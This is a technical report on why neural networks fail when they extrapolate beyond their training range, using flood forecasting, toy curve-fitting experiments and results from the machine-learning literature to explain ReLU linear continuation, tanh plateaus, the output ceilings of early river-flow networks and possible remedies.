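# How neural networks fail when predicting beyond the range of their training data: evidence from hydrology and other fields

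## What it means to predict beyond the training data

Extrapolation is prediction for a case outside the range of a model's training data, in its inputs, its true output, or both. The training range of a variable, which hydrologists call the calibration range, is the interval between its smallest and largest values in those data. Flood forecasting routinely reaches the limits of this range. A hydrologist may fit a model to 30 years of rainfall and river flow data but need it most for a flood larger than any in those 30 years.

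Floods larger than any in the training record are to be expected. If the climate holds steady and the years are independent, the largest flood in 60 years is as likely to fall in the second half as in the first, so the next 30 years have an even chance of beating a 30-year record. Real records are about that long. *Probabilistic Behavior of Floods of Record in the United States* (Douglas and Vogel, 2006) used gauges with records of 9 to 115 years, with a median of 44. The margin can also be large. *The weight of the flood-of-record in flood frequency analysis* (St. George and Mudelsee, 2019) compared the two largest floods at each US gauge and found that the largest was 20% bigger on average, and more than double the second largest at 7.3% of the gauges.

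The July 2021 flood on the river Ahr in western Germany is a recent and much worse case. The highest flow previously recorded at the Altenahr gauge was 236 cubic metres per second, in 2016, according to CEDIM's disaster-research report *Hochwasser Mitteleuropa, Juli 2021*. Estimates of the 2021 peak range from about 1,000 to 1,300 cubic metres per second. Historical reconstructions put a flood in 1804 at a similar size, but there was no gauge there then, so the training data of a model fitted to the gauge record would not have included it. Even the estimated size of the 2021 flood is partly an extrapolation. Gauges measure the height of the water, which hydrologists convert to flow using a curve fitted to past measurements, and Mohr and colleagues (2023) report in *The July 2021 flood event* that the water often rose beyond the end of those curves.

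Hydrologists grade floods by return period, the average number of years between events of at least a given size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and the US Geological Survey's *Floods* warns that having one does not lower the chance of another the next year. A 30-year record therefore has only a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of including a 100-year flood.

### Networks and river models

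A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. The results become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer usually just takes a weighted sum. Without activation functions, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of its inputs, and its output plotted against any single input would be a straight line.

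This report refers to three activation functions. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has the same S shape but ranges from 0 to 1. Both are bounded, so they saturate, meaning that a larger input hardly changes the output once it is near the upper limit. Tanh of 1 is 0.76 and tanh of 3 is 0.995, so doubling the input from 3 to 6 adds less than 0.005. ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns the larger of its input and 0, so it has no upper limit.

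Training starts from random weights. A computer calculates the network's predictions for the training data, averages the squared errors, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that average. It repeats this many thousands of times. The average includes only errors on the training data, so training never directly penalises bad predictions for other inputs.

A rainfall-runoff model predicts the flow of a river from the weather over its catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on the river. A network can serve as one. The older alternative is the conceptual model, which represents the catchment as a few linked water stores. The simplest has a single bucket. Rain fills it, and each day a fixed share of the contents, say one fifth, drains into the river. Suppose the bucket holds 40 mm of water (a depth spread over the whole catchment, the same unit as for rain):

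| Day | Rain (mm) | Storage after rain (mm) | Outflow (mm) | Left over (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 16 | 64 |

The outflow is a specific discharge, which is river flow divided by catchment area, in millimetres per day. If 260 mm of rain had fallen on day 2 instead of 60 mm, the storage would have reached 300 mm and the outflow 60 mm. The bucket model handles 260 mm of rain the same way as 60 mm and still accounts for all the water.

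Conceptual models used in practice have more stores than this, for snow, soil and groundwater, but still few parameters. Swedish hydrologists first applied HBV, a standard one, about 50 years ago. It makes sense to treat conceptual models as the simplest kind of process-based model, which is built from equations for physical processes. Textbooks often separate the two, but Seibert and Bergström (2022), in *A retrospective on hydrological catchment modelling based on half a century*, find the division rather illogical because HBV obeys the water balance, which is a physical law.

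Somebody still has to choose the one fifth. Calibration is the adjustment of parameters until the simulated flow best matches the measured flow, and its usual yardstick is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which dates from 1970:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect simulation scores 1. A score of 0 means the simulation is no better than predicting the mean every day, and a negative score means it is worse. If the river in the example actually ran at 8, 26 and 14 mm, the squared errors add up to 4 + 36 + 4 = 44, the squared departures from the mean of 16 add up to 168, and the NSE is 0.74. The peak accounts for 36 of the 44. Seibert and Bergström count this as a drawback, because the score gives too much weight to flood peaks and too little to low flows and total volume.

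In *HydroTuring*, a set of physics tests for river models, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite complaint, that the largest floods are too rare to carry much weight in squared-error scores. Both complaints can be right, because one flood day counts for far more than one ordinary day, but a 30-year record has about 11,000 days and perhaps a handful of great floods. A high NSE can also hide other faults. Li and colleagues fitted two conceptual models to the same synthetic record, one that conserves water and one that loses 15% of it. Their NSE scores were 0.97 and 0.93, and a common guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good.

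Hydrologists normally guard against mere curve fitting with a split-sample test, in which they calibrate a model on some years and score it on others. This is a weak test of extrapolation. If they calibrate on 20 years out of 30, there is a two-in-three chance that those years include the largest flood, in which case the remaining 10 years contain no flood beyond the range of the calibration data.

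### Four ways to be outside the data

With one input, "outside" has an obvious meaning. With several it has at least four, and they come apart.

The simplest criterion considers each variable separately. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) count a case as extrapolation if at least one of its features falls outside that feature's range in the training data. Such a case lies outside the box formed by the training ranges.

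A stricter criterion replaces the box with the convex hull, which *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) defines as the smallest convex set containing all the points. On a two-dimensional plot, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points. The hull always fits inside the box and usually excludes its corners.

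Then there are new combinations of familiar values. A river may have seen heavy rain and deep snow, but never heavy rain on deep snow. Li and colleagues give a sense of how many combinations a record must miss: divide six variables, such as rain, temperature and soil water, into ten bands each, and there are a million combinations, of which 40 years of daily data can visit at most 1.5%. (Many of the million are physically impossible, so the figure exaggerates the gap somewhat.)

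Finally, the true output may exceed anything in the record, whether or not the inputs do. Mohr and colleagues, citing an earlier analysis, note that some of Germany's major floods followed only moderate rain on exceptionally wet ground.

The one-bucket river can illustrate all four. In this example, each day of its record is a point on a chart of rain against water already in the store. Three days form the corners of a triangle: no rain on an empty store, no rain on a store of 150 mm, and 80 mm of rain on a store of 60 mm. All other days fall inside the triangle, and the largest outflow is 30 mm. We can now consider four new days.

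| Rain (mm) | Water already in store (mm) | True outflow (mm) | What is outside the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 22 | The rain, which is above its range |
| 60 | 10 | 14 | The point, which is outside the triangle though both values are in range |
| 40 | 100 | 28 | The combination, if no recorded day comes near it, though it is inside the triangle |
| 75 | 145 | 44 | The outflow, which is above its range though rain and storage are not |

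The last of these days is the dangerous one. It lies outside the triangle, but a forecaster who checked only whether each input was in range would get no warning. The day with 90 mm of rain breaks a rainfall record but produces an ordinary flow.

### Is every prediction an extrapolation?

One argument is that predicting beyond the training data matters little as a distinct problem, because networks do it all the time. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined extrapolation as predicting at a point outside the convex hull of the training data. They argued that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull, even when it comes from the same source as the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) contains an earlier, briefer version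 of this argument: the volume of a high-dimensional body lies almost entirely near its surface, so a new sample tends to land beyond the points already drawn.

A short calculation shows the effect even with the more generous box. Take N training points and one new point, all from the same continuous distribution. On a single variable, the new value is equally likely to hold any rank among the N + 1 values. It is the largest with probability 1/(N + 1) and the smallest with the same probability, so it stays within the training range with probability (N − 1)/(N + 1). If there are d independent variables, it stays within range on all of them with probability

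((N − 1)/(N + 1))ᵈ

which is close to e^(−2d/N). For N = d = 1,000 that is about 0.14. Six new points in seven fall outside the training range somewhere, although nothing about the world has changed.

More data soon solves the problem for the box. With a million points and the same 1,000 variables, the probability is 0.998. The hull requires far more points. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992), in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, proved that for d independent, uniformly distributed variables, the number of points whose hull fills most of the cube grows roughly as 2.136ᵈ. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, but as a rough guide it implies about 2,000 points for 10 variables, 4 million for 20, and 10³³ for 100.

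Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from ImageNet, a standard collection. They ran the images through a trained network, which computes 512 internal numbers for each image, and counted how many test images fell in the hull of the training images using only a few of those numbers. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since networks do very well on such images, the researchers concluded that lying outside the hull does not indicate that a prediction will be bad.

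That conclusion seems right, but it only concerns the hull. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objected that the hull had been drawn in the wrong space. He took small image classifiers with 128 units in the last hidden layer and trained a second network to compress those units' 128 outputs to a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all test images lay inside the hull.

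Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated something like this by showing that data on a one-dimensional curve can still fall outside the hull if the curve winds through many dimensions. The disagreement is therefore about whether to measure along the curve or across the space around it, and it has no purely mathematical answer. Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment with 16 numbers per image is more useful. About half the test images fell inside the hull and half outside, but this was an unreliable guide to whether the classifier was right. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better guide in most of his set-ups. He tested only handwritten digits and small photographs, so his results do not settle the question for rivers.

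River models show why the convex hull is the wrong test for extrapolation. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 196 Swiss catchments. Each prediction uses 1,847 numbers, made up of five weather variables for each of 365 days and 22 fixed properties of the catchment. By the hull test, almost every prediction is an extrapolation, whether it is for a drizzly day or a record flood. Yet the network's median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) in years outside the training period was 0.84. Being outside the hull can't explain what goes wrong in great floods, because the same is true of predictions for drizzly days.

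The difference lies in which values leave their range, and how far. In the calculation with 1,000 variables, a new point falls outside the observed range in about two variables on average, typically by a small margin and in variables that may hardly affect the answer. A storm with twice the rain of any in the data is far outside the range of the quantity that makes the river rise. Baste and colleagues accept that extrapolation is hard to define for data with many dimensions, but they designed the storms in their experiment to lie at the edge of the observed rainfall or beyond it. In most documented failures, in hydrology and elsewhere, either a quantity that drives the answer goes past its observed values or the new cases come from conditions absent from the training data, such as a warmer climate. The broader term "out-of-distribution" describes data from a different distribution than the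 training data, whether or not any single value leaves the training range.

In all these cases, the training data are consistent with more than one answer. Dubois and colleagues state formally that infinitely many functions agree with the true one everywhere inside the training box and disagree with it outside. Which of them a trained model follows depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that come from its form and training and apply where the data do not determine the answer. The bucket model's inductive bias is that it keeps releasing one fifth of its contents however full it gets. In large floods, as the USGS page explains, the soil is saturated and essentially all the rain runs off. A bucket model calibrated on ordinary weather could therefore badly underestimate the peak of such a flood, though a hydrologist can see the assumption responsible in a single line of the model.

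## A network trained on part of a curve

A neural network's predictions beyond its training range depend on assumptions, as the bucket model's do, but nobody writes the network's assumptions down. They follow from its activation function and its trained weights. We can still work them out exactly when the network has one input and the curve is known. Our example is a network with a single layer of ReLU units between its input and its output, trained on data from the curve y = x² between x = −3 and x = 3.

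### Straight lines and plateaus

Each unit contributes a·ReLU(wx + b) to the output, where a, w and b are its weights. This contribution is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a sloping straight line on the other, so each unit adds one kink. The sum of these contributions is a series of connected straight segments. Training can place many kinks close together where the data curve, but the output is a straight line beyond the last kink.

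Suppose training puts a kink at every half unit from −2.5 to 2.5, with each kink exactly on the parabola. The network is then

f(x) = 9 − 5.5(x + 3) + Σ ReLU(x − k), for k = −2.5, −2, ..., 2.5

(Two further units, whose kinks cancel, supply the term −5.5(x + 3).) Inside the training range, the network's error is never more than 0.0625. The last piece is the chord from x = 2.5 to x = 3, which rises from 6.25 to 9, a slope of 5.5. The network continues along this line for all x beyond 3, so at x = 10 it gives 9 + 5.5 × 7 = 47.5, but the true value is 100. The error beyond x = 3 is (x − 3)(x − 2.5), which grows without limit.

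A bigger network hardly helps. The last column shows what happens with 120 chords in place of 12:

| x | True value | 12 chords | 120 chords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.5 | 14.95 |
| 6 | 36 | 25.5 | 26.85 |
| 10 | 100 | 47.5 | 50.65 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 542.5 | 586.15 |

The extra pieces cut the largest error inside the training range by a factor of 100, but they reduce the shortfall of 52 at x = 10 by only 3. Even with infinitely many pieces, the last chord would only become the tangent at x = 3, which reaches 51 at x = 10.

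Real training places kinks less neatly, but the result is the same. Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, fitted an eight-unit ReLU network to x² between 0 and 1. Its mean squared error in that range was about 0.00005, but between 1 and 2 it continued in a straight line. To get a warning of such errors, they trained 100 copies on different random samples and used the band containing 68% of the predictions as an error bar. The band widened beyond x = 1, but from about x = 1.25 the true curve lay outside it. This is probably because all 100 copies continued in straight lines with different slopes, so the band measured the differences between them but not the error they shared.

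More data inside the range does not help the network predict beyond it either. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted 12-unit networks to x² on [−3, 3] with between 5 and 150 data points. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, while the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly moved the kinks to better places.

The output of a tanh network instead settles at a constant. The output is c + Σ aᵢ tanh(wᵢx + bᵢ), and far to the right every tanh is close to 1 or −1, depending on the sign of wᵢ. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that tanh and logistic networks of any depth approach their constants exponentially fast. The rate depends on the weights, and a unit with a small weight levels off slowly, so the output may keep changing beyond the data. Rocha and colleagues fitted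 64 logistic units to the same parabola, and the output kept climbing past 9 before levelling off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

The logistic network's error keeps growing because its output levels off while x² does not. They describe this failure as gentler than the ReLU failure because the error stays bounded, but only the output does. At x = 10 the logistic network's output is almost 80 too low, while the ReLU network's is about 50 too low. A plateau is the worse failure for a quantity that keeps rising, such as the flow of a flooding river, and many early river-flow networks had a bounded function at the output as well.

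Inferring a network's behaviour from one of its units is risky. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers (the networks behind today's language models), is flat far to the left and rises to the right. But the GELU network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² rose on both sides, because some of its units had negative input weights and so rose to the left. At x = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000.

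Neither ReLU nor tanh networks can extrapolate sin x far beyond their training range. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) trained 512-unit networks on points between −5 and 5. Outside that interval, the ReLU network continued in a straight line and the tanh network levelled off. They also proved that, far enough along any direction, a ReLU network of any depth approaches a linear function and a tanh network of any depth approaches a constant, so neither can keep repeating the curve. For instance, a ReLU network that fits the sine up to x = π ends with a slope of about −1. If it continues at that slope, it falls to about −6.3 by 3π, while the sine stays between −1 and 1.

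In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a tanh network with five hidden layers (layers between input and output) on sin x from −π to π. Within that range, its mean error was 0.3% of the average size of the sine. From π to 3π, the error was 155.9%, which is worse than the 100% error of a network that always outputs 0.

### How soon the straight line begins

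Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear because it has a finite number of kinks, but this matters little if the last kink lies far beyond the data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a more useful result on how quickly the network becomes linear.

Their theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer and squared-error training, in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime. This is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. Training then amounts to an older statistical method, kernel regression, which is much easier to analyse. Choose any direction v from the origin, go out to the point tv, and then move a further distance h in the same direction. The theorem states that

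[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → βᵥ as t → ∞

where the slope βᵥ depends on the training data and on the direction. The gap between the two sides shrinks at a rate of 1/t, so going twice as far out halves the bound on it.

Real networks are finite, so Xu and colleagues also trained finite networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variance in every case. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) later extended the theorem to networks with more layers.

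A ReLU network can also match some functions that are not linear overall, because its slope can differ between directions. The sum |x₁| + |x₂| is linear along every ray from the origin, and with suitable settings the networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments extrapolated it correctly. They failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots. For |x|, which has one input, Rocha and colleagues report essentially no error, provided the corner lies inside the training range. They also caution that a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if it is trained on data that cover only three of them, it will not produce the other 47.

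A network can fail to extrapolate even a linear function correctly. Xu and colleagues give two conditions under which their idealised network succeeds. With d inputs, it recovers the function exactly from 2d training points if they include a point along each of d perpendicular directions and another directly opposite it. More realistically, the network approaches the right answer as data accumulate if the training distribution includes a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through, such as a disc around the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the training data broke this condition, for example by covering only positive values of x₁. These requirements are stricter than those of ordinary linear regression, which needs only d independent points, because a ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction and needs data in all of them. Rainfall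 is never negative, so it fails the condition unless the modeller first shifts it so that zero falls within its range.

In an earlier experiment, small networks fell far short of this ideal. Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, trained networks with three hidden layers of eight units to output the same number they were given. They trained the networks on numbers from −5 to 5 and tested them on whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. The errors below are averages over 100 networks for each activation function. Always answering 0 would give an error of 500.

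| Activation function | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None (a purely linear network) | below 0.0001 |
| PReLU (ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs) | 14.7 |
| ReLU | 83.6 |
| Logistic | 493.2 |
| Tanh | 493.7 |

A network that copied numbers correctly between −5 and 5, but output 5 for every larger number and −5 for every smaller one, would have a mean error of about 495, which explains the last two figures. An infinitely wide ReLU network would have learned the target exactly, because the target is linear and the data cover both directions from zero, but these networks had 24 hidden units each. Their outermost linear pieces were presumably a little too steep or too shallow, which would produce a small error at 5 and a much larger one at 1,000. A few runs that failed outright may also have raised the ReLU average.

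### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Under the universal approximation theorem, a sufficiently large neural network can approximate any continuous function to within any chosen tolerance, provided the inputs stay within a bounded, closed set chosen in advance. Summaries of the theorem often omit this restriction, which makes it seem to contradict the results above. The 120-chord network is an example for the set [−3, 3]. A different network would work for [−10, 10], but no ReLU network stays close to x² along the whole line, since every such network is linear far enough from zero in either direction. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable network exists. Training on data from [−3, 3] may not find the network that works on [−10, 10], as nothing in those data favours it over networks that fail outside [−3, 3].

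Aguilar and colleagues make this point precise. In place of the sine, consider its degree-9 Taylor polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π the two curves never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 800 at 3π. Someone with only noisy measurements from the training window is unlikely to be able to tell which curve produced them.

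How little depends on three quantities: the number of measurements n, the typical gap ε between the curves inside the window (its root mean square) and the standard deviation σ of the noise. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing between the two curves, there is at least one of them for which its chance of being right is no more than

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 100 measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. Reaching 95% would take at least 50,000 measurements. And these are only two of the infinitely many curves that fit the data.

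Without noise, the sine and the polynomial are distinguishable in principle, but that did not help the networks extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues trained the same tanh network on exact values of the polynomial instead of the sine. Beyond π, its error was 154.3% against the sine, almost the same as before, and 100.5% against the polynomial it was trained on. Whichever curve the network was trained on, its predictions beyond π did not follow that curve.

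Cross-validation, the usual way to choose between models, has the same weakness as the split-sample test, because the points it holds back come from the same window as the training points. In 300 trials on sin x, Aguilar and colleagues used it to choose between sine and cosine inputs, two sets of polynomial inputs and plain x. It made the right choice in 81.3% of trials and picked a polynomial in the rest. When they instead held back a strip just beyond the end of the training data, they got the right choice every time. This method requires data for that strip. In a flood record, the strip would consist of the largest floods, which a modeller most needs for training.

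### Drift towards a constant

Some experiments seem to contradict the idea that predictions continue along straight lines without limit. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks that take images or text as input, each represented by thousands of numbers. They tested these networks on increasingly unfamiliar data, such as corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects and reviews by new customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. Across eight datasets, predictions moved closer to a fixed value as the data became more unfamiliar.

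That value was roughly the constant output that gives the lowest average training error. For squared error, this is the mean of the training outputs. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers. After training, the weights of the later layers respond strongly to the few patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar image produces these patterns only weakly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the constants that each unit adds to its sum, and in the trained networks these constants alone gave something close to the best constant answer.

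The same researchers report exceptions to this drift. Images that they had altered to fool a classifier produced stronger signals than normal ones and moved the predictions away from the constant. When the researchers blurred photographs of faces, the predictions of a network that estimated age drifted towards the constant. But when they added speckled noise, the network gave higher and higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

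Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and linear growth to architecture. A classifier outputs probabilities, which are bounded, and many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. A plain regression network with few inputs has neither constraint. This can only be part of the explanation, because Kang and colleagues also saw the drift in networks trained with squared error to predict unbounded quantities, and they found the same shrinking signals in small networks without normalisation.

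The way an input becomes unfamiliar probably matters more. Xu and colleagues' theorem describes what happens as every input is multiplied by an ever larger number, whereas a rotated digit or a sketch changes the pattern of pixels but keeps their values in roughly the usual range. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of limited size and mostly concerns ReLU networks without added constants, in which doubling the input exactly doubles the output. Such a network may therefore respond weakly to an odd pattern, but its response becomes 1,000 times as strong if that pattern is multiplied by 1,000. A record storm is mainly a larger value of a familiar input, so it is more like the inputs in Xu and colleagues' theorem than like a sketch of a familiar object.

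Neither behaviour gives the right answer. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than an absurd one. Kang and colleagues made use of the drift by training networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is −3.5, so a network that drifts towards the averages will decline. Their networks declined more and more often on unfamiliar images, while a standard classifier never did, because it wasn't trained with that option. The predictions were no more accurate, but the system gave fewer wrong answers.

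### Remedies and what they assume

The data do not determine how a curve continues, so every remedy has to add an assumption. The most direct way is to supply a better input. Pastore and Carnini gave their eight-unit network both x and x², and it followed the parabola much more closely between 1 and 2. With x² as an input, the target is a weighted sum of the inputs, so a straight-line continuation is correct. Xu and colleagues' theorem still does not guarantee an exact answer, because the points (x, x²) lie on a curve and leave most directions in the plane without data. Climate modellers apply the same idea when they choose inputs on physical grounds. This approach requires knowing which inputs to supply, and Pastore and Carnini warn that irrelevant ones can make the results worse.

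For the sine, Aguilar and colleagues replaced the input x with the pair (sin x, cos x). With the same architecture, the error beyond π fell from 155.9% to 0.3%. Every x between π and 3π corresponds to a point on the unit circle that the training data already cover, so the network no longer has to extrapolate. But if the true curve had been the Taylor polynomial, the error of the same predictions would have been 99.8%.

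Another experiment by Aguilar and colleagues shows how much the error can depend on the choice of transformation. The curves x² and 4ˣ⁻¹ both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and they stay close in between. At x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns x² into a straight line, while taking the logarithm of y alone does the same for 4ˣ⁻¹. The researchers fitted straight lines to noisy data with x between 1 and 2. With the matching transformation, the mean errors between 2 and 10 were 3.2% for x² and 12.8% for the exponential. When they took the logarithm of y alone for data from x², the error exceeded 9,999%.

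A model can have the right input and still extrapolate badly. Given the correct logarithms for x², a neural network still had an error of 83%. The same happened with real data on planets outside the solar system. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to the size of its orbit and the mass of its star, and in logarithms the relation is a straight line. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets with small orbits and tested them on 481 with larger ones. Linear regression on the logarithms had an average error of 3.8%, compared with 60.9% for a neural network with the same inputs.

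Building a partly correct assumption into a network can make its predictions outside the training range worse than building in none. On an artificial problem with four interacting periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues supplied sines and cosines for only some of the inputs. The error outside the training range was between 0.50 and 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a network given no sines or cosines. In a related test, they supplied all the sines and cosines but set the frequency 10% too low. The error outside the training range was about 30 times larger than with the correct frequency, but the error inside it was slightly smaller, so the mistake could not be detected from the fit to the training data.

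Pretraining on other data can supply an assumption, but it does not remove the need for one. TimesFM is a forecasting model pretrained on large collections of time series. Without further training, it continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%. It also continued the Taylor polynomial as if it were a sine, with an error of 99.8%. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, had an error of 226% when given plain x and 0.1% when Aguilar and colleagues gave it sines and cosines instead.

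It is also possible to build the assumption into the activation function. Ziyin and colleagues proposed one that they call Snake:

x + sin²(ax)/a

The sine term adds a repeating component, and the added x ensures that the function never decreases. This makes training easier, because a plain sine has endless equivalent settings in which training can get stuck. A wide enough Snake network can provably approximate any reasonably smooth periodic function along the whole line, but the proof, like the universal approximation theorem, shows only that suitable weights exist. A trained Snake network continued sin x with the right frequency and a slightly wrong height.

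Finding those weights is hard. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, report that Snake networks consistently failed to extend periodic signals, whether *a* was fixed or adjustable. In one test, they trained a single Snake unit on data from another Snake unit with *a* = 1. They started *a* between 0.7 and 1.3, and it reached 1 in only a small minority of runs. In larger networks, training often raised the frequency and used the units as nearly straight pieces to join the data points. Their best results came from a method that assumes from the start that the signal is periodic. It trains populations of networks, each with its own guess at the period, and breeds new guesses from the most successful.

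Dakhmouche and Gorji tried a less specific change, summing logistic sub-networks of different depths. The mean squared error beyond the training range fell from 1.17 to 0.08 for a sine, but rose from 0.002 to 0.008 for tanh, which a standard network already extrapolated well. A sum of logistic networks still levels off, so any improvement on the sine must be limited to some distance beyond the training range.

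Xu and colleagues put the known nonlinear step into the architecture and leave only linear steps for training. Their main example is the shortest route through a network of roads. A classic algorithm finds it by repeating one update:

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

A graph neural network has a similar structure. It applies one small network to each neighbour of a point and combines the results, usually by adding them. With a sum, the small network has to approximate the minimum, which is nonlinear, and it fails outside the training range. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the small network only has to learn to add two numbers, and a ReLU network can extrapolate that. In the paper's experiments, graph networks with a built-in minimum did much better on graphs with unfamiliar structures and road lengths, although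 the training graphs still had to be varied enough.

Other networks have arithmetic built into their design. Wu and colleagues studied networks that multiply the outputs of their layers together. Beyond the training range, these networks follow polynomials instead of straight lines, and under conditions like those of Xu and colleagues they can recover a quadratic exactly. The polynomial has to be of the right degree, though. When Xu and colleagues used squaring as the activation function, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer network, which produces polynomials of higher degree, did not. Trask and colleagues built a unit that can add, subtract, multiply and divide. After training on sequences of 10 steps, it extrapolated most operations almost perfectly, even to sequences of 1,000 steps. But when it divided on those long sequences, its errors were more than nine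 times those of an untrained network, because dividing by a very small number magnifies any slight inaccuracy.

Engression, a method that Shen and Meinshausen published in 2025, relies on a weaker assumption about the curve and a stronger one about the noise. Aguilar and colleagues note that it assumes the curve only rises or only falls, and that the noise is added to the input before the curve is applied. Suppose that y = (x + noise)², with x between 1 and 3 and noise between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 3, the outcomes range from 2.5² = 6.25 to 3.5² = 12.25. Because the curve is rising, the largest noise produces the highest outcomes, so they show the curve's shape up to an input of 3.5. Engression trains a network to reproduce the whole spread of outcomes, so it keeps this information, which ordinary regression loses by averaging.

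If the noise is added after squaring, as in y = x² + noise, the spread at x = 3 gives no information about the curve beyond that point. River records probably contain both kinds of noise, since errors in measured rainfall enter before the catchment responds and errors in measured flow enter after it. Even when the assumption holds, the gain extends only as far beyond the data as the noise does, which is half a unit in this example.

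## River-flow networks of the 1990s and 2000s

Hydrologists first tried neural networks on rivers in the early 1990s, and within a few years they had run into the extrapolation problem. Later papers often cite Minns and Hall's *Artificial neural networks as rainfall-runoff models* (1996) for it. Minns and Hall made up sequences of storms, routed them through a single simulated nonlinear reservoir instead of a real river, and trained networks to reproduce the outflow. The reservoir was like the bucket described earlier, except that the share of water it released depended on how full it was. The data contained no measurement errors that could explain a poor result. The networks fitted the outflow closely, but their performance depended on the seemingly routine choice of standardisation factors, which convert flows to the scale on which the network works.

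### The output ceiling

Many of these networks had a logistic output unit, so modellers had to rescale the flows to lie between 0 and 1. If a modeller divided every flow by the largest one in the training data, an output of 1 represented that flow, and the network could never predict a larger one, however much rain fell.

The usual precaution was to leave some room at the top. Dawson, Harpham and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of artificial neural network techniques for flow forecasting*, scaled their data to between 0.1 and 0.9, so that a somewhat larger flood could fall between 0.9 and 1. If the training flows run from 0 to 400 cubic metres per second (m³/s), an output of y from such a network converts back to a flow of 500y − 50. Since y stays below 1, no prediction can exceed 450 m³/s. In general, if the training flows run from Qmin to Qmax and the modeller scales them to between a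 and b,

ceiling = Qmax + (Qmax − Qmin) × (1 − b)/(b − a)

Scaling to 0.1–0.9 therefore raises the ceiling above the highest training flow by an eighth of the training range, and scaling to 0.2–0.8, another common choice, raises it by a third. With the Ahr's pre-2021 record of 236 m³/s as the training maximum, the ceiling would have been about 266 or 315 m³/s, far below the 1,000 m³/s or more that the river reached in 2021.

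A network also has trouble getting near its ceiling. For the river with flows up to 400 m³/s, the table shows how the predicted flow depends on the weighted sum that enters the output unit:

| Weighted sum | Output | Predicted flow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 316 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 400 |
| 3.2 | 0.961 | 430 |
| 4.2 | 0.985 | 443 |
| 5.2 | 0.995 | 447 |

Raising the sum by 1 adds 116 m³/s in the middle of the range. At the top of the training range, successive increases of 1 add 30, 12 and 5 m³/s.

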